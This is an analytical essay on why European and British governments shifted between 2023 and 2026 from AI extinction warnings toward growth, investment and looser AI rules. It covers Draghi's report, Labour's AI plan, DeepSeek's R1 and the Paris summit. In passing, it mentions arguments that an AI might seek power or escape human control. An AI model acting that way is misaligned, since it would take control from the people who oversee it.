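The simplest explanation for the fall in attention is that nothing terrible happened. In the usual story of catastrophe, AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then turns lethal. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), written in December of that year, argues that none of the steps this requires had appeared between 2023 and 2025. A busy minister might well have reasoned the same way. That reasoning is weak, because most of the warnings were about more capable future systems and gave no date. Sunak's adviser did mention two years, but as the time in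 which AI might become dangerous enough to cause mass death, not as a forecast that it would. The explanation is also incomplete, because alarm can rise without a disaster. The alarm of 2023 followed a product launch and some open letters, and a researcher's resignation post was enough to set off another wave in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

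Useful products may have mattered more. By mid-2025 Anthropic was reportedly earning more than $333 million a month, Kraus notes, and workplace studies were finding noticeable gains in productivity. Millions of people could now weigh warnings about AI's future against their own experience of using it. The Ipsos results and the parliamentary speeches fit this explanation. In Chueri and Törnberg's sample, 55 per cent of the proposals politicians mentioned for responding to AI's effects on work involved adoption and investment, while 22 per cent involved regulation or restriction. But politicians are likely to talk about productivity when the subject is work, and the figures do not show that anyone stopped worrying about extinction.

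A third possibility is that critics persuaded politicians to stop listening. Some critics thought the warnings were holding back a useful technology. Techdirt's review describes the warnings as a campaign paid for by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. It puts the movement's spending on AI risk at $1.6 billion. Other critics wanted governments to regulate AI more, starting with discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that fears of extinction became the main focus in 2023 and drew attention away from harms already happening. These fears also brought governments closer to the industry, because officials relied on companies for technical expertise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months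 later the company was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly complains that long-term concerns attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Critics of the extinction warnings probably gave politicians respectable reasons to drop the subject once they wanted to, rather than persuading them to drop it. Harkness expressed scepticism in the week of the extinction statement, and *Big Bang, Low Bar*, published in August 2023, was already replying to people who called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and compared the warnings to a religion. Governments heard these criticisms and still held the Bletchley summit. If the AI Now Institute's argument had persuaded them, they should have turned to present harms, but Britain's AI institute gave up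 its work on bias in 2025. The evidence that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns is also weak. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported survey experiments in which doomsday headlines did not make people care less about immediate harms. Those experiments tested ordinary readers, though, and a ministry with limited staff may find it harder to attend to both.

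The departure of leaders who had championed safety, the last suggested explanation, cannot explain why leaders who stayed also changed their focus. President Biden left the White House in January 2025, and his departure changed American policy a great deal. Sunak lost the July 2024 election, but his departure at first moved British policy towards legislation, because his ministers had declined to legislate and Labour came in promising to. On the continent, Macron and von der Leyen stayed in office throughout. Von der Leyen had quoted the extinction warning in September 2023, but in February 2025 she went to Paris and announced a €200 billion investment fund for AI.

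### Governments as a cause of their own inattention

Falling attention is a cause of the shift to growth if governments lost interest because everyone else had, but mostly a symptom if they stopped talking about catastrophe because they wanted to talk about growth. Governments have a lot of control over what other people discuss, as the British debates show from the period while attention was rising. Newspapers covered the risk of extinction heavily in May 2023, but the language used in Parliament that year centred on the summit Sunak had arranged. The summit gave members something to debate, and once it was over they had less reason to return to the subject.

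France is the clearest case of a policy change that came before any large fall in attention visible in the available figures. Kraus notes that it began planning the third summit well before Trump's election. By then it had already opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, in November 2023. That was within six months of the extinction statement and a week after Bletchley, when attention to catastrophe warnings was still close to its peak.

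The French hosts then gave catastrophe warnings even less attention. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, describes an opening speaker telling delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Because the programme had no place for safety work, companies and researchers presented theirs in hotels around the city. Discussion of current harms was also muted, which suggests the organisers had lost patience with more than warnings about distant ones.

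Being in government may itself encourage this. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI's effect on work as an opportunity, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. This may be because ministers promote new investments while the opposition's role is to criticise the government. The study did not follow the same parties into office, so it does not prove that holding power changes anyone's view, but it does suggest that what politicians say in parliament depends partly on whether they are in government, as well as on what they believe.

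In Britain the order of events is harder to establish. Labour promised its AI bill after attention peaked in 2023, then delayed it during a period for which there is no good count of extinction coverage or of public worry about extinction. Lower attention would have made the delay politically easier, because fewer people would have been asking about the bill. That might help explain why the delay lasted, but it doesn't explain what ministers wanted to do instead.

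### Whether the warnings deserved less attention

Some people think that governments were right to move on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of one of the two most prominent arguments for catastrophe, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful and might therefore try to take it from people. The paper notes that the other prominent argument, about runaway self-improvement, has also met objections. It argues that unprecedented concern from governments ought to have an equally strong argument behind it. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* reports that researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt found that ChatGPT could not acquire new skills without human help, and concluded that it posed no existential threat. One of the researchers complained that the fear was preventing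 people from adopting the technology.

The second objection is much weaker. The warnings were about what later systems might do, which tests on ChatGPT could not settle. The philosophical objection is more serious, but a government does not need proof before it takes precautions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* applies the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before it can safely be ignored. Since nobody had shown that the probability was tiny, doubts about the argument for catastrophe were at least as good a reason for further research and testing as for moving on to other issues.

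Governments had paid for further research. At Bletchley the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, with the support of more than 30 countries, including France. Bengio chaired it and about 100 experts wrote it. They presented an interim version in Seoul and published the full 298 pages in January 2025. According to *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the forecaster Wildeford, the experts found emerging evidence that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and they considered whether it might permanently escape human control. They thought future progress could be anywhere from slow to extremely rapid, and that methods for managing the risks were still immature. Weeks after publication, the Paris organisers put discussion of the report in a back room, a decision Wildeford calls "dangerously wrong" and expects France to regret.

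A careful reassessment of the danger is unlikely to explain the French change, because the summit's organisers gave the evidence less attention just as more of it became available. If the French government thought the evidence was poor, the summit was a good opportunity to say why. The governments had chosen Bengio as chairman themselves, and the report left the pace of progress open, which weakens the objection that a report he chaired was always likely to find something to worry about.

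Britain still acknowledged the danger, at least in words. In a passage that Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary and the minister responsible for the delayed bill, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He could still believe the warnings of 2023 while his government prioritised something else.

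## 2024: weak growth reshapes policy in Brussels and London

Kyle's government put growth first. Labour had won the July 2024 election on a promise of the highest sustained growth in the G7. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, warned the EU that its economy was growing too slowly to pay for its climate, welfare and defence plans. Officials in London and Brussels looked to AI for some of the growth they wanted, and came to treat AI rules as a possible obstacle to it. But both economies had been weak for years, so slow growth does not by itself explain why policy changed when it did.

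### How far behind they had fallen

The best-known figure for the EU's economic lag behind the United States comes from Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). At 2015 prices, the gap between American and EU output widened from slightly more than 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. In *Draghi's report charts the path forward*, Mallia, writing as head of the employers' group on an EU advisory committee, called the gap "a worrying 30%".

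According to a footnote in the report, the gap in any single year is "only indicative", because it depends heavily on the choice of prices and exchange rates. Adjusted for what money buys in each place, the gap was 12 per cent. America's faster-growing population also explains part of its lead. The EU's output per person, adjusted for prices, was already 31 per cent lower than America's in 2002 and had fallen only slightly further behind, to 34 per cent lower, by the time of the report.

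EU labour productivity rose from 22 per cent of the American level in 1945 to 95 per cent in 1995, then fell back below 80 per cent. The EU's workforce is also about to shrink, and by 2040 it will be losing close to two million workers a year. Draghi calculates that if productivity keeps growing at 0.7 per cent a year, its average since 2015, that will be only enough to keep total output steady until 2050.

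Britain's slowdown dates from the financial crisis. On official figures, output per hour grew by about 2 per cent a year in the decade before 2008 and by roughly half a per cent a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, it would have risen by more than a third over the next sixteen years instead of by less than a tenth. Pay growth slowed with productivity, and average earnings in 2024 were only slightly higher than in 2008 after inflation.

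### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi traced most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to the main information technology sectors. Excluding those sectors, productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year in the EU between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.8 per cent in the United States, a difference the report treats as close to zero. Europe had largely missed the commercial side of the internet. Its biggest spenders on research were still carmakers, while in the United States software companies and then digital platforms had replaced car and drug companies as the biggest spenders.

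Draghi saw AI as a second chance for Europe. He thought it had probably lost cloud computing for good, but that its manufacturers, drug companies and energy firms could still gain a great deal by building AI into what they already did well. He acknowledged that estimates of AI's effect on overall productivity were uncertain. The report also cited a survey in which almost 70 per cent of respondents wanted governments to restrict AI to protect jobs, so he knew that voters might not share his enthusiasm.

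The report gives several reasons why Europe produces so few large technology companies. Only 5 per cent of the world's venture capital is raised in the EU, against 52 per cent in the United States. Draghi thinks this is partly because different national rules, taxes and regulators leave start-ups with less to gain from expanding across Europe, and so less reason to raise money. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. European companies also pay two to three times the American price for electricity and four to five times for gas.

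The list also includes regulation. According to the report, the EU has around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The report objects to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that might never happen. Its example from the AI Act is the computing threshold above which general-purpose models face extra duties.

Draghi also makes the fixed-cost argument that Mensch made for Mistral, adding that the larger companies able to afford compliance are often not European. But he departs from the French conclusion, warning that competitiveness policy should not become a defence of "national champions", because protecting them can stifle competition and innovation.

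Draghi's report listed many causes, and regulation was not its main finding, but he was blunter about digital rules in public. ANSA (2024) reported that he said of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, that "we are killing our companies".

### From the report to the simplification programme

Von der Leyen had asked for Draghi's report in September 2023. By the time it appeared she had won a second term, and according to the European Commission many of its recommendations went into her political guidelines and the letters setting out new commissioners' tasks. In January 2025 the Commission turned the recommendations into a five-year plan, the Competitiveness Compass. According to the Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness*, Draghi's most pressing recommendations directly inspired 90 per cent of the plan's flagship initiatives.

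To simplify EU rules, the Commission set out to cut the cost of reporting to authorities by at least a quarter for all companies and by 35 per cent for small ones. Its main method was the omnibus, a single law that amends several others. The first, in February 2025, dealt with environmental reporting, and the Commission later announced a digital omnibus that would also cover the AI rules.

The Commission's claim that Draghi inspired its programme is only partly convincing, because von der Leyen had already promised to cut reporting duties by a quarter in the speech announcing his appointment. Leaders often commission reports from eminent outsiders to support a direction they already have in mind. Draghi's report still made a routine promise much more urgent and named the AI Act as one of the laws to review.

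A year after publishing the report, Draghi went further, telling a conference in Brussels on 16 September 2025 that the EU should pause the AI Act's high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, 2025). He did not object to the stages already in force, saying that the bans had caused no major complications and that the codes of practice signed by most major developers had made responsibilities clearer. He also wanted enforcement to rest on assessing models after their release, according to the text of the speech in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025).

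Draghi had therefore changed his target. His report had criticised the computing threshold for general-purpose models, but his speech left those rules alone and criticised the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in health and critical infrastructure. As evidence, he told the audience that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. That figure may be a fair warning about digital laws in general, but it does not measure the effect of the high-risk duties, which no company had yet had to follow.

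More than 50 organisations, including the European Consumer Organisation, had already made a similar objection in July, when they warned the Commission against using simplification to deregulate without "credible evidence" that this was necessary or would work. Another problem with the requested pause was that some drawbacks of a rule only appear once companies start to apply it. Draghi could reply that by then small firms might already have dropped products or moved abroad, and that it is easier to reverse a delay than to rebuild an industry.

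Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*, described the speech as adding weight to talks already under way about delaying the Act. In July, executives from more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and Draghi's support made that request respectable to people who would have dismissed it as corporate lobbying. By the time he spoke, the Commission had also accepted that its digital package might ease the AI rules.

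### Labour's growth mission and the Clifford plan

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 put growth first among its five "missions". Its chapter on growth also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the promise in softer terms, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Labour evidently did not yet think it had to choose between growth and AI regulation.

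Nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford was an unlikely person to lead a move away from safety, because he had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak and, as an adviser in June 2023, had made the remark about the next two years that led to alarmed newspaper coverage.

AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), a blog post from an American free-market think tank, argued on 6 September that Labour was giving up Britain's lead in AI safety to focus on using AI in public services. It cited Clifford's appointment, the dismissal of a policy adviser who had co-founded the AI Safety Institute, and a plan to spend less on the institute's San Francisco office. It also cited £1.3 billion of cancelled investments, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh.

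The cancelled investments don't fit this account well. A government that had decided to bet on AI for growth would be unlikely to start by scrapping its largest research computer, and ministers said their predecessors had never set aside the money. The cuts seem to reflect a shortage of money at the Treasury, which is itself a result of slow growth. The post's date is more useful, because it shows that an outside observer could already describe a British turn from safety to adoption two months before Trump's election and more than four months before DeepSeek released R1.

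The government published Clifford's plan on 13 January 2025 and said it would take forward all fifty recommendations. Most concern supply and adoption, including proposals to increase Britain's public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, set up "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster, open up public data and use AI much more widely in schools, hospitals and offices.

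The plan calls Britain's existing approach to regulation "a source of strength relative to other more regulated jurisdictions", plainly meaning the EU, and says the government should be careful to preserve it. Britain had no general AI law and left AI to existing regulators for medicines, finance and other sectors, which a developer choosing where to invest might well prefer. Clifford wanted those regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation. If that failed, the government could consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk.

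The plan says that well-designed regulation can speed up adoption, because hospitals and banks will not buy systems they do not trust, and it recommends continued support for the AI Safety Institute. It also says Britain is behind the EU on copyright and asks for rules on training data that are at least as competitive as Europe's. It is hard to read as an argument against testing a handful of frontier models. But it did give ministers a reason to hesitate over any new AI law, which would look like a retreat from the light regulation they had described as a national selling point.

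### Does regulation explain the gap?

The stagnation explanation is that growth was weak, politicians blamed regulation for it, and they then relaxed or postponed rules on AI. The weakness of growth is well supported, though the size of the gap with America depends on the measure. Politicians' belief that regulation was holding growth back could explain what they did even if it was wrong, since governments often act on mistaken theories. Whether the belief was true still matters, because if the evidence for it was weak, something else must have made regulation an attractive thing to blame.

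The most direct test is *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. It compares 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to find which differences could explain why the United States spends a larger share of its GDP on research and development.

| Factor | Share of the EU–US gap in research spending | 95 per cent confidence interval |
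|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 42.6 to 59.4 |
| Mix of industries | 48% | 39.5 to 56.5 |
| Public research spending | 34% | 26.1 to 41.9 |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% | 5.8 to 18.2 |
| Market integration | 8% | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4.0 to 9.7 |

The shares add up to about 155 per cent because the factors overlap, so the table cannot show how much of the gap would close if the EU fixed one of them. It does suggest that regulation explains only a small part of the gap. Regulation's estimated effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in 2,000 resamplings of the data it never explained more than 40 per cent of the gap.

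The study is weaker on the question that mattered to ministers because it explains research spending, not growth in output. It also measures strictness with an OECD index of product market regulation, which mostly covers barriers to competition such as licensing and state ownership. A country could score well on that index and still have burdensome privacy or AI laws.

Tomić and Dragičević also looked at what happened to patents after particular EU laws. For AI, they found that European applications were 98 per cent higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, while American ones were 79 per cent higher. But the Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021, and most of its duties were still years away, so the comparison shows at most that the proposal did not immediately deter inventors. The GDPR is a better test, because companies had to obey it and no large subsidy programme came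 with it. After 2018, European patents in privacy technology grew by 23 per cent and American ones by 47 per cent. Among patents with an international set of applicants or inventors, which tend to be more valuable, growth was higher in Europe, at 71 per cent compared with 44 per cent in America. The GDPR figures can therefore be used for or against Draghi's argument, depending on which patents are counted.

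The paper also tries to test whether Europe is losing its AI researchers to America, and finds that European companies' patents rely more on inventors living in America than American companies' patents do on inventors living in Europe. This is weak evidence for or against a brain drain, because the people most relevant to Draghi's complaint, such as a French researcher who has moved to California, count as American inventors.

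Csernatoni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about causes in *The EU's AI Power Play*, though without the statistics, arguing that a fragmented market, cautious investors and dependence on American cloud companies hold back European AI far more than regulation does. The EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States. Csernatoni concedes that a reputation for strict rules can put off founders and investors even if the rules are mild. That would be a real harm, which neither patent counts nor an index of competition law would measure well, and politicians who constantly say that Europe is overregulated would be partly responsible for it.

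Much of Draghi's own report supports these critics, since it lists finance, market fragmentation and energy as problems alongside regulation. Those other problems persisted. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that European electricity could still cost two to three times as much as American electricity, and that having thousands of separate energy providers made it very hard to distribute renewable power efficiently.

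### Why the AI rules became the target

The step from blaming regulation for slow growth to relaxing AI rules is the least obvious one. The EU's high-risk duties had never applied, so they cannot have caused two decades of slow growth. Supporters of delaying them argued that they would make things worse, based on forecasts and experience with other laws. The connection is weaker still in Britain, where Labour's bill concerned only frontier models. Testing those models would probably have had little effect on productivity in a British warehouse or hospital.

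Cost probably explains much of the choice. Draghi wanted the EU to raise investment by around five percentage points of GDP a year, partly with joint public funding, and member states would have fought over the debt. Integrating capital markets requires national governments to give up powers they have guarded for decades. Postponing a rule needs a vote but hardly any money. By September 2025 the Commission was crediting its simplification measures with €8.4 billion in savings, about 0.05% of the EU's yearly output. That was tiny beside the investment Draghi had asked for, but the Commission could point to it after a few months.

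The British chancellor, who had little room to borrow, faced the same temptation. Leaving AI lightly regulated cost the Treasury nothing, while the supercomputer would have cost £800 million. Slow growth therefore pushed governments towards deregulation both by making growth more urgent and by leaving them less money to pursue it in other ways.

### An old problem and a new policy

A 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen is the best evidence that stagnation alone was not enough to move policy from AI safety to growth. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament on 13 September that industry faced "strong economic headwinds", named the difficulty of doing business as one of its three main challenges, promised to cut reporting duties and announced that Draghi would write his report. A few minutes later she quoted the extinction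 warning and asked lawmakers to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible.

The business lobby DIGITALEUROPE responded that day in *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023). It praised her plans for competitiveness, including the choice of Draghi, but regretted her "pessimistic portrayal of AI". Worry about growth was thus already shaping Commission policy in 2023, but it had not yet turned the Commission against AI rules.

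Immediate economic pressure was not obviously lighter then, either. Inflation was still high, and although the price of gas had fallen from over €300 per megawatt-hour to about €35 in a year, the energy crisis was a recent memory. Britain had already had fifteen years of weak growth when Sunak hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley. Weak growth alone was therefore not enough to make Brussels or London drop AI safety, since both took it up while growth was already weak. Weak growth also doesn't explain the change in the United States, where the economy had grown faster than Europe's for two decades but the government turned away from AI safety more abruptly than any ally did.

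One explanation is that the same worry about weak growth has different effects at different stages of a law. In 2023 von der Leyen could call the AI Act "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law", on the theory that clear rules would build trust and give companies one set of requirements across the EU. Nobody was yet paying to comply. Once the Act was in force and its August 2026 deadline was approaching, companies had to hire lawyers and document their systems, and the costs became much easier to see than the benefits. Similarly, Labour's two promises of 2024 would not conflict until the government had to turn its manifesto commitment on AI into a bill and explain it to the companies that ministers were asking to invest.

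Stagnation is therefore a good explanation for why governments that lost interest in safety turned to adoption and investment, and why Brussels and London used such similar language despite having very different laws. The turn had also begun before Trump's victory and DeepSeek's R1, since Draghi had published his report and Clifford had his commission by September 2024.

Weak growth does much less to explain the timing of particular decisions. Europe's economic problems were nearly the same in September 2025 as in September 2024, yet over that year Draghi went from asking for simpler AI rules to asking for a pause. In the same period, a Chinese company released a cheap and powerful model, Macron hosted a summit devoted largely to investment, Trump began threatening tariffs over technology rules, and the EU fell behind in preparing its own standards.

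## January and February 2025: DeepSeek's model and the Paris summit

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. European officials discussed R1 a great deal before the summit, and according to some accounts, it was one of the reasons leaders there said so little about safety.

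### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. This helps with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in late December. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes how researchers trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on questions whose answers a computer could check. R1-Zero tried each question 16 times, and the software rewarded attempts that beat the average for that question. Nobody had to write out solutions for it to copy. During training, its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers added example conversations and further training to produce R1.

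DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone use or alter the model and sell products based on it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that R1 was not fully open source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. A French or British company could still run R1 on its own servers without paying DeepSeek or sending it data.

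The widely cited cost of DeepSeek's R1, about $5.6 million, is for V3, the model R1 was built from. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Because it is a rental price for one training run, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 Nvidia chips used. DeepSeek revealed the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, $294,000, only in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

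DeepSeek probably saved a lot of money, but it is hard to tell how much. One estimate put V3's cost at a fiftieth of comparable models', implying they cost about $280 million each, while Scientific American put rivals' costs in the tens of millions. DeepSeek also benefited from what others had spent. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), in *Challenging US dominance*, a brief for the EU's security think tank, note that DeepSeek drew on research behind Meta's Llama models and needed American chips. Researchers at OpenAI suspected that R1 had learned from their models' answers. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that V3's training data from the web would have included some text written by AI.

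Investors reacted a month after V3's cost became public and a week after R1's release. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing $589 billion of its value, according to Bloomberg figures carried by The Edge Singapore. The loss was more than twice the previous one-day record for a single company. The French think tank Ifri (2025) compared the American alarm with the reaction to Huawei's launch of smartphones with advanced chips, and saw both as part of a pattern of recurring media frenzy about foreign rivals. The share price reflected investors' guesses about future demand for chips and was a poor guide to what R1 could do, but its fall made the story hard for politicians to miss.

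### Two lessons for Europe

Some French officials concluded that China was catching up and that Europe had to move faster. Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state investment programme France 2030, told POLITICO that "Stargate and DeepSeek are wakeup calls" and asked whether Europeans wanted American or Chinese culture to shape every chatbot's answers (republished as Kritik Bakis, *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI*, 2025). Stargate was the $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure that Trump had announced on 21 January. Macron's office said France must "not let this revolution pass it by" (Fortune, 4 February 2025). At the summit, Macron promised a "Notre Dame strategy" for AI, named after the cathedral's rapid rebuilding (Hallam, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, 2025).

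Others took comfort from the low price. If a small company with restricted access to chips could match OpenAI, perhaps a European one could too. Justin Vaïsse, head of the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that helped organise the summit, told POLITICO that the Americans had relied on "brute force" but "the Chinese did better", and regretted that Europeans had not found "that back door" themselves. An unnamed French official involved in the summit told The Irish Times (*Europe tries to close the large gap*, 2025) that some players wanted people to believe it was "game over", and that the news from China proved them wrong. The most senior politician to make a similar argument was von der Leyen, who said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that global leadership was "still up for grabs", though she did not mention DeepSeek.

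These lessons imply different spending priorities. A government that fears being outbuilt should pay for data centres, while one that thinks it can catch up with less computing power should pay for researchers and efficient methods. European leaders mostly chose data centres. Bômont and Rühlig complained in July that the Commission's main AI plan, published in April, seemed to overlook computing efficiency altogether. The Commission could answer that cheaper models will attract more users and so increase the demand for computing power. But its spending looks more like a response to Stargate than an attempt to apply DeepSeek's methods.

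Neither lesson leads directly to weaker rules. Two days after Nvidia's fall, Smuha, the legal scholar who wrote the introduction to the AI Act, told Kroet and Khatsenkova (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe's AI innovators?*, that regulation, such as limits on chip exports, need not stand in the way of innovation. Chip limits are an imperfect comparison, because a shortage of chips can push engineers to use them better, while paperwork does not help them train a model cheaply. Beijing's rules on what DeepSeek's chatbot may say about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan are a better example for Smuha's argument, because the company produced a leading model despite this fairly intrusive regulation.

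### What happened in Paris

France had already named its event the AI Action Summit in 2024. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the policy analyst Laura Caroli explains that "action" meant adoption, and that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity instead of risk management. France also wanted a much broader event. Bletchley was limited to 100 people, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The Paris summit's five themes included work, culture and AI in the public interest.

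The summit's original goals were sustainability and inclusivity, according to POLITICO. In the two weeks before the opening, the emphasis moved to promoting European companies, and one European official called the result "a Cannes festival" of start-ups. This shift is the best evidence that DeepSeek changed something. But POLITICO credits Stargate at least as much, and quotes an Ifri researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, saying that the American announcement "knocked everyone out". At a lunch in mid-January, about a week before either piece of news, business leaders including Mistral's Arthur Mensch had already told Macron that Europe risked losing the race.

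On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, mainly in data centres. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that this included up to €50 billion from MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, and €20 billion from the Canadian asset manager Brookfield. These two foreign investors might therefore supply almost two-thirds of the total. Macron compared the total with Stargate in the United States, which is fair after adjusting for population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France. Both investment totals were pledges, and neither government was putting up most of the money.

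Von der Leyen's InvestAI plan, announced on 11 February, aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this the day before, and the EU was to contribute €50 billion, drawing first on existing programmes. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for companies and researchers to train the most complex models (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). Von der Leyen said the EU had already set up 12 smaller AI factories over the previous few months, at a cost of €10 billion, so public computing was EU policy before R1 appeared.

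Safety was part of one of the summit's five themes, but the organisers removed the safety panels from the official programme at the last minute, according to DGA Group. Caroli notes that many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had kept them, but that none presented its safety framework at the summit. A British official complained to DGA Group that 950 of the 1,000 guests were "irrelevant for dealing with the challenges posed by frontier models".

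The closing statement had 61 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain. They agreed to widen access to AI and to study its effects on jobs and the environment. The statement lists safety among its priorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, but Torchio found no substantial commitment to safety in it.

### The order of events

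| Date | Event | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | France names the AI Action Summit | Before V3 and R1 |
| September 2024 | Draghi publishes his report | Before V3 and R1 |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its AI action plan | A week before R1 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate | |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses $589 billion in value | Investors react to DeepSeek |
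| 9 February | Macron announces €109 billion | Macron compares it with Stargate |
| 10 February | Macron promises simpler rules | Macron says Europe should "synchronize with the United States" |
| 11 February | Von der Leyen launches InvestAI | Her speech does not mention DeepSeek |
| 11 February | The Commission's work programme includes simpler digital rules | Continues a promise of 2023 |

Macron told CNN, in an interview carried by Egypt Independent, that he wanted simpler rules so that Europe would match the United States, where Trump had just scrapped Biden's AI rules. He also spoke of "killing some crazy regulations". Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* likewise attributed the pressure on Brussels to Trump, and reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had promised to apply EU rules in a business-friendly way.

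Politicians' silence about DeepSeek is only weak evidence that it did not influence them. A Chinese vice-premier and the American vice-president, JD Vance, were both at the summit, and a European leader might reasonably have avoided praising a Chinese company in front of either. Vaïsse, who had less reason to be careful, discussed both DeepSeek and regulation with POLITICO before the summit. He said of legislation that "maybe we have gone too far", but did not cite R1 as the reason. He was passing on Macron's view that Europe would win respect only by reaching the frontier of innovation.

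### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Bômont and Rühlig list Australia, Italy, Taiwan and India as having banned DeepSeek from government devices. DeepSeek's terms allowed it to store users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. South Korea's data protection authority found that the company had sent more than a million people's personal information to China without their consent.

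These measures show that DeepSeek's model could lead officials to enforce rules as well as question them. They are still compatible with the shift to growth, because a government can ban a Chinese app from its offices while relaxing the rules for its own companies. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, who handled EU policy for the AI company Hugging Face, told Euronews that European developers could gain if foreign models struggled to comply with EU law. Bômont and Rühlig wanted the EU to keep enforcing strict ethical and security standards, partly because DeepSeek was trying to build AI that equals or exceeds human abilities, which they feared could escape human control.

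### How much did DeepSeek change?

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich attributes the summit's turn from risk to opportunity first to French ambition and the movement for open-source AI, and then to DeepSeek, which arrived "like a flash flood" and made everyone think harder about geopolitical competition. That order seems right. IPS Journal's *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump* reports that people in Brussels discussed that week's news as a sign that Europe might still have a chance, when the Commission was already turning towards industrial policy. DeepSeek made an existing argument more exciting and probably made it easier to ask investors for money.

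DeepSeek explains the changes to AI law much less well. R1 is a general-purpose model, so if fear of Chinese competition had driven the EU's legal decisions, the rules for such models should have been the first it relaxed. Instead, the EU kept those rules on schedule and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had little to do with DeepSeek.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told The Irish Times during the week of the summit that he expected a push to weaken or slow down the rules. He was right, but anyone who had read Draghi's report could have predicted this without knowing about R1.

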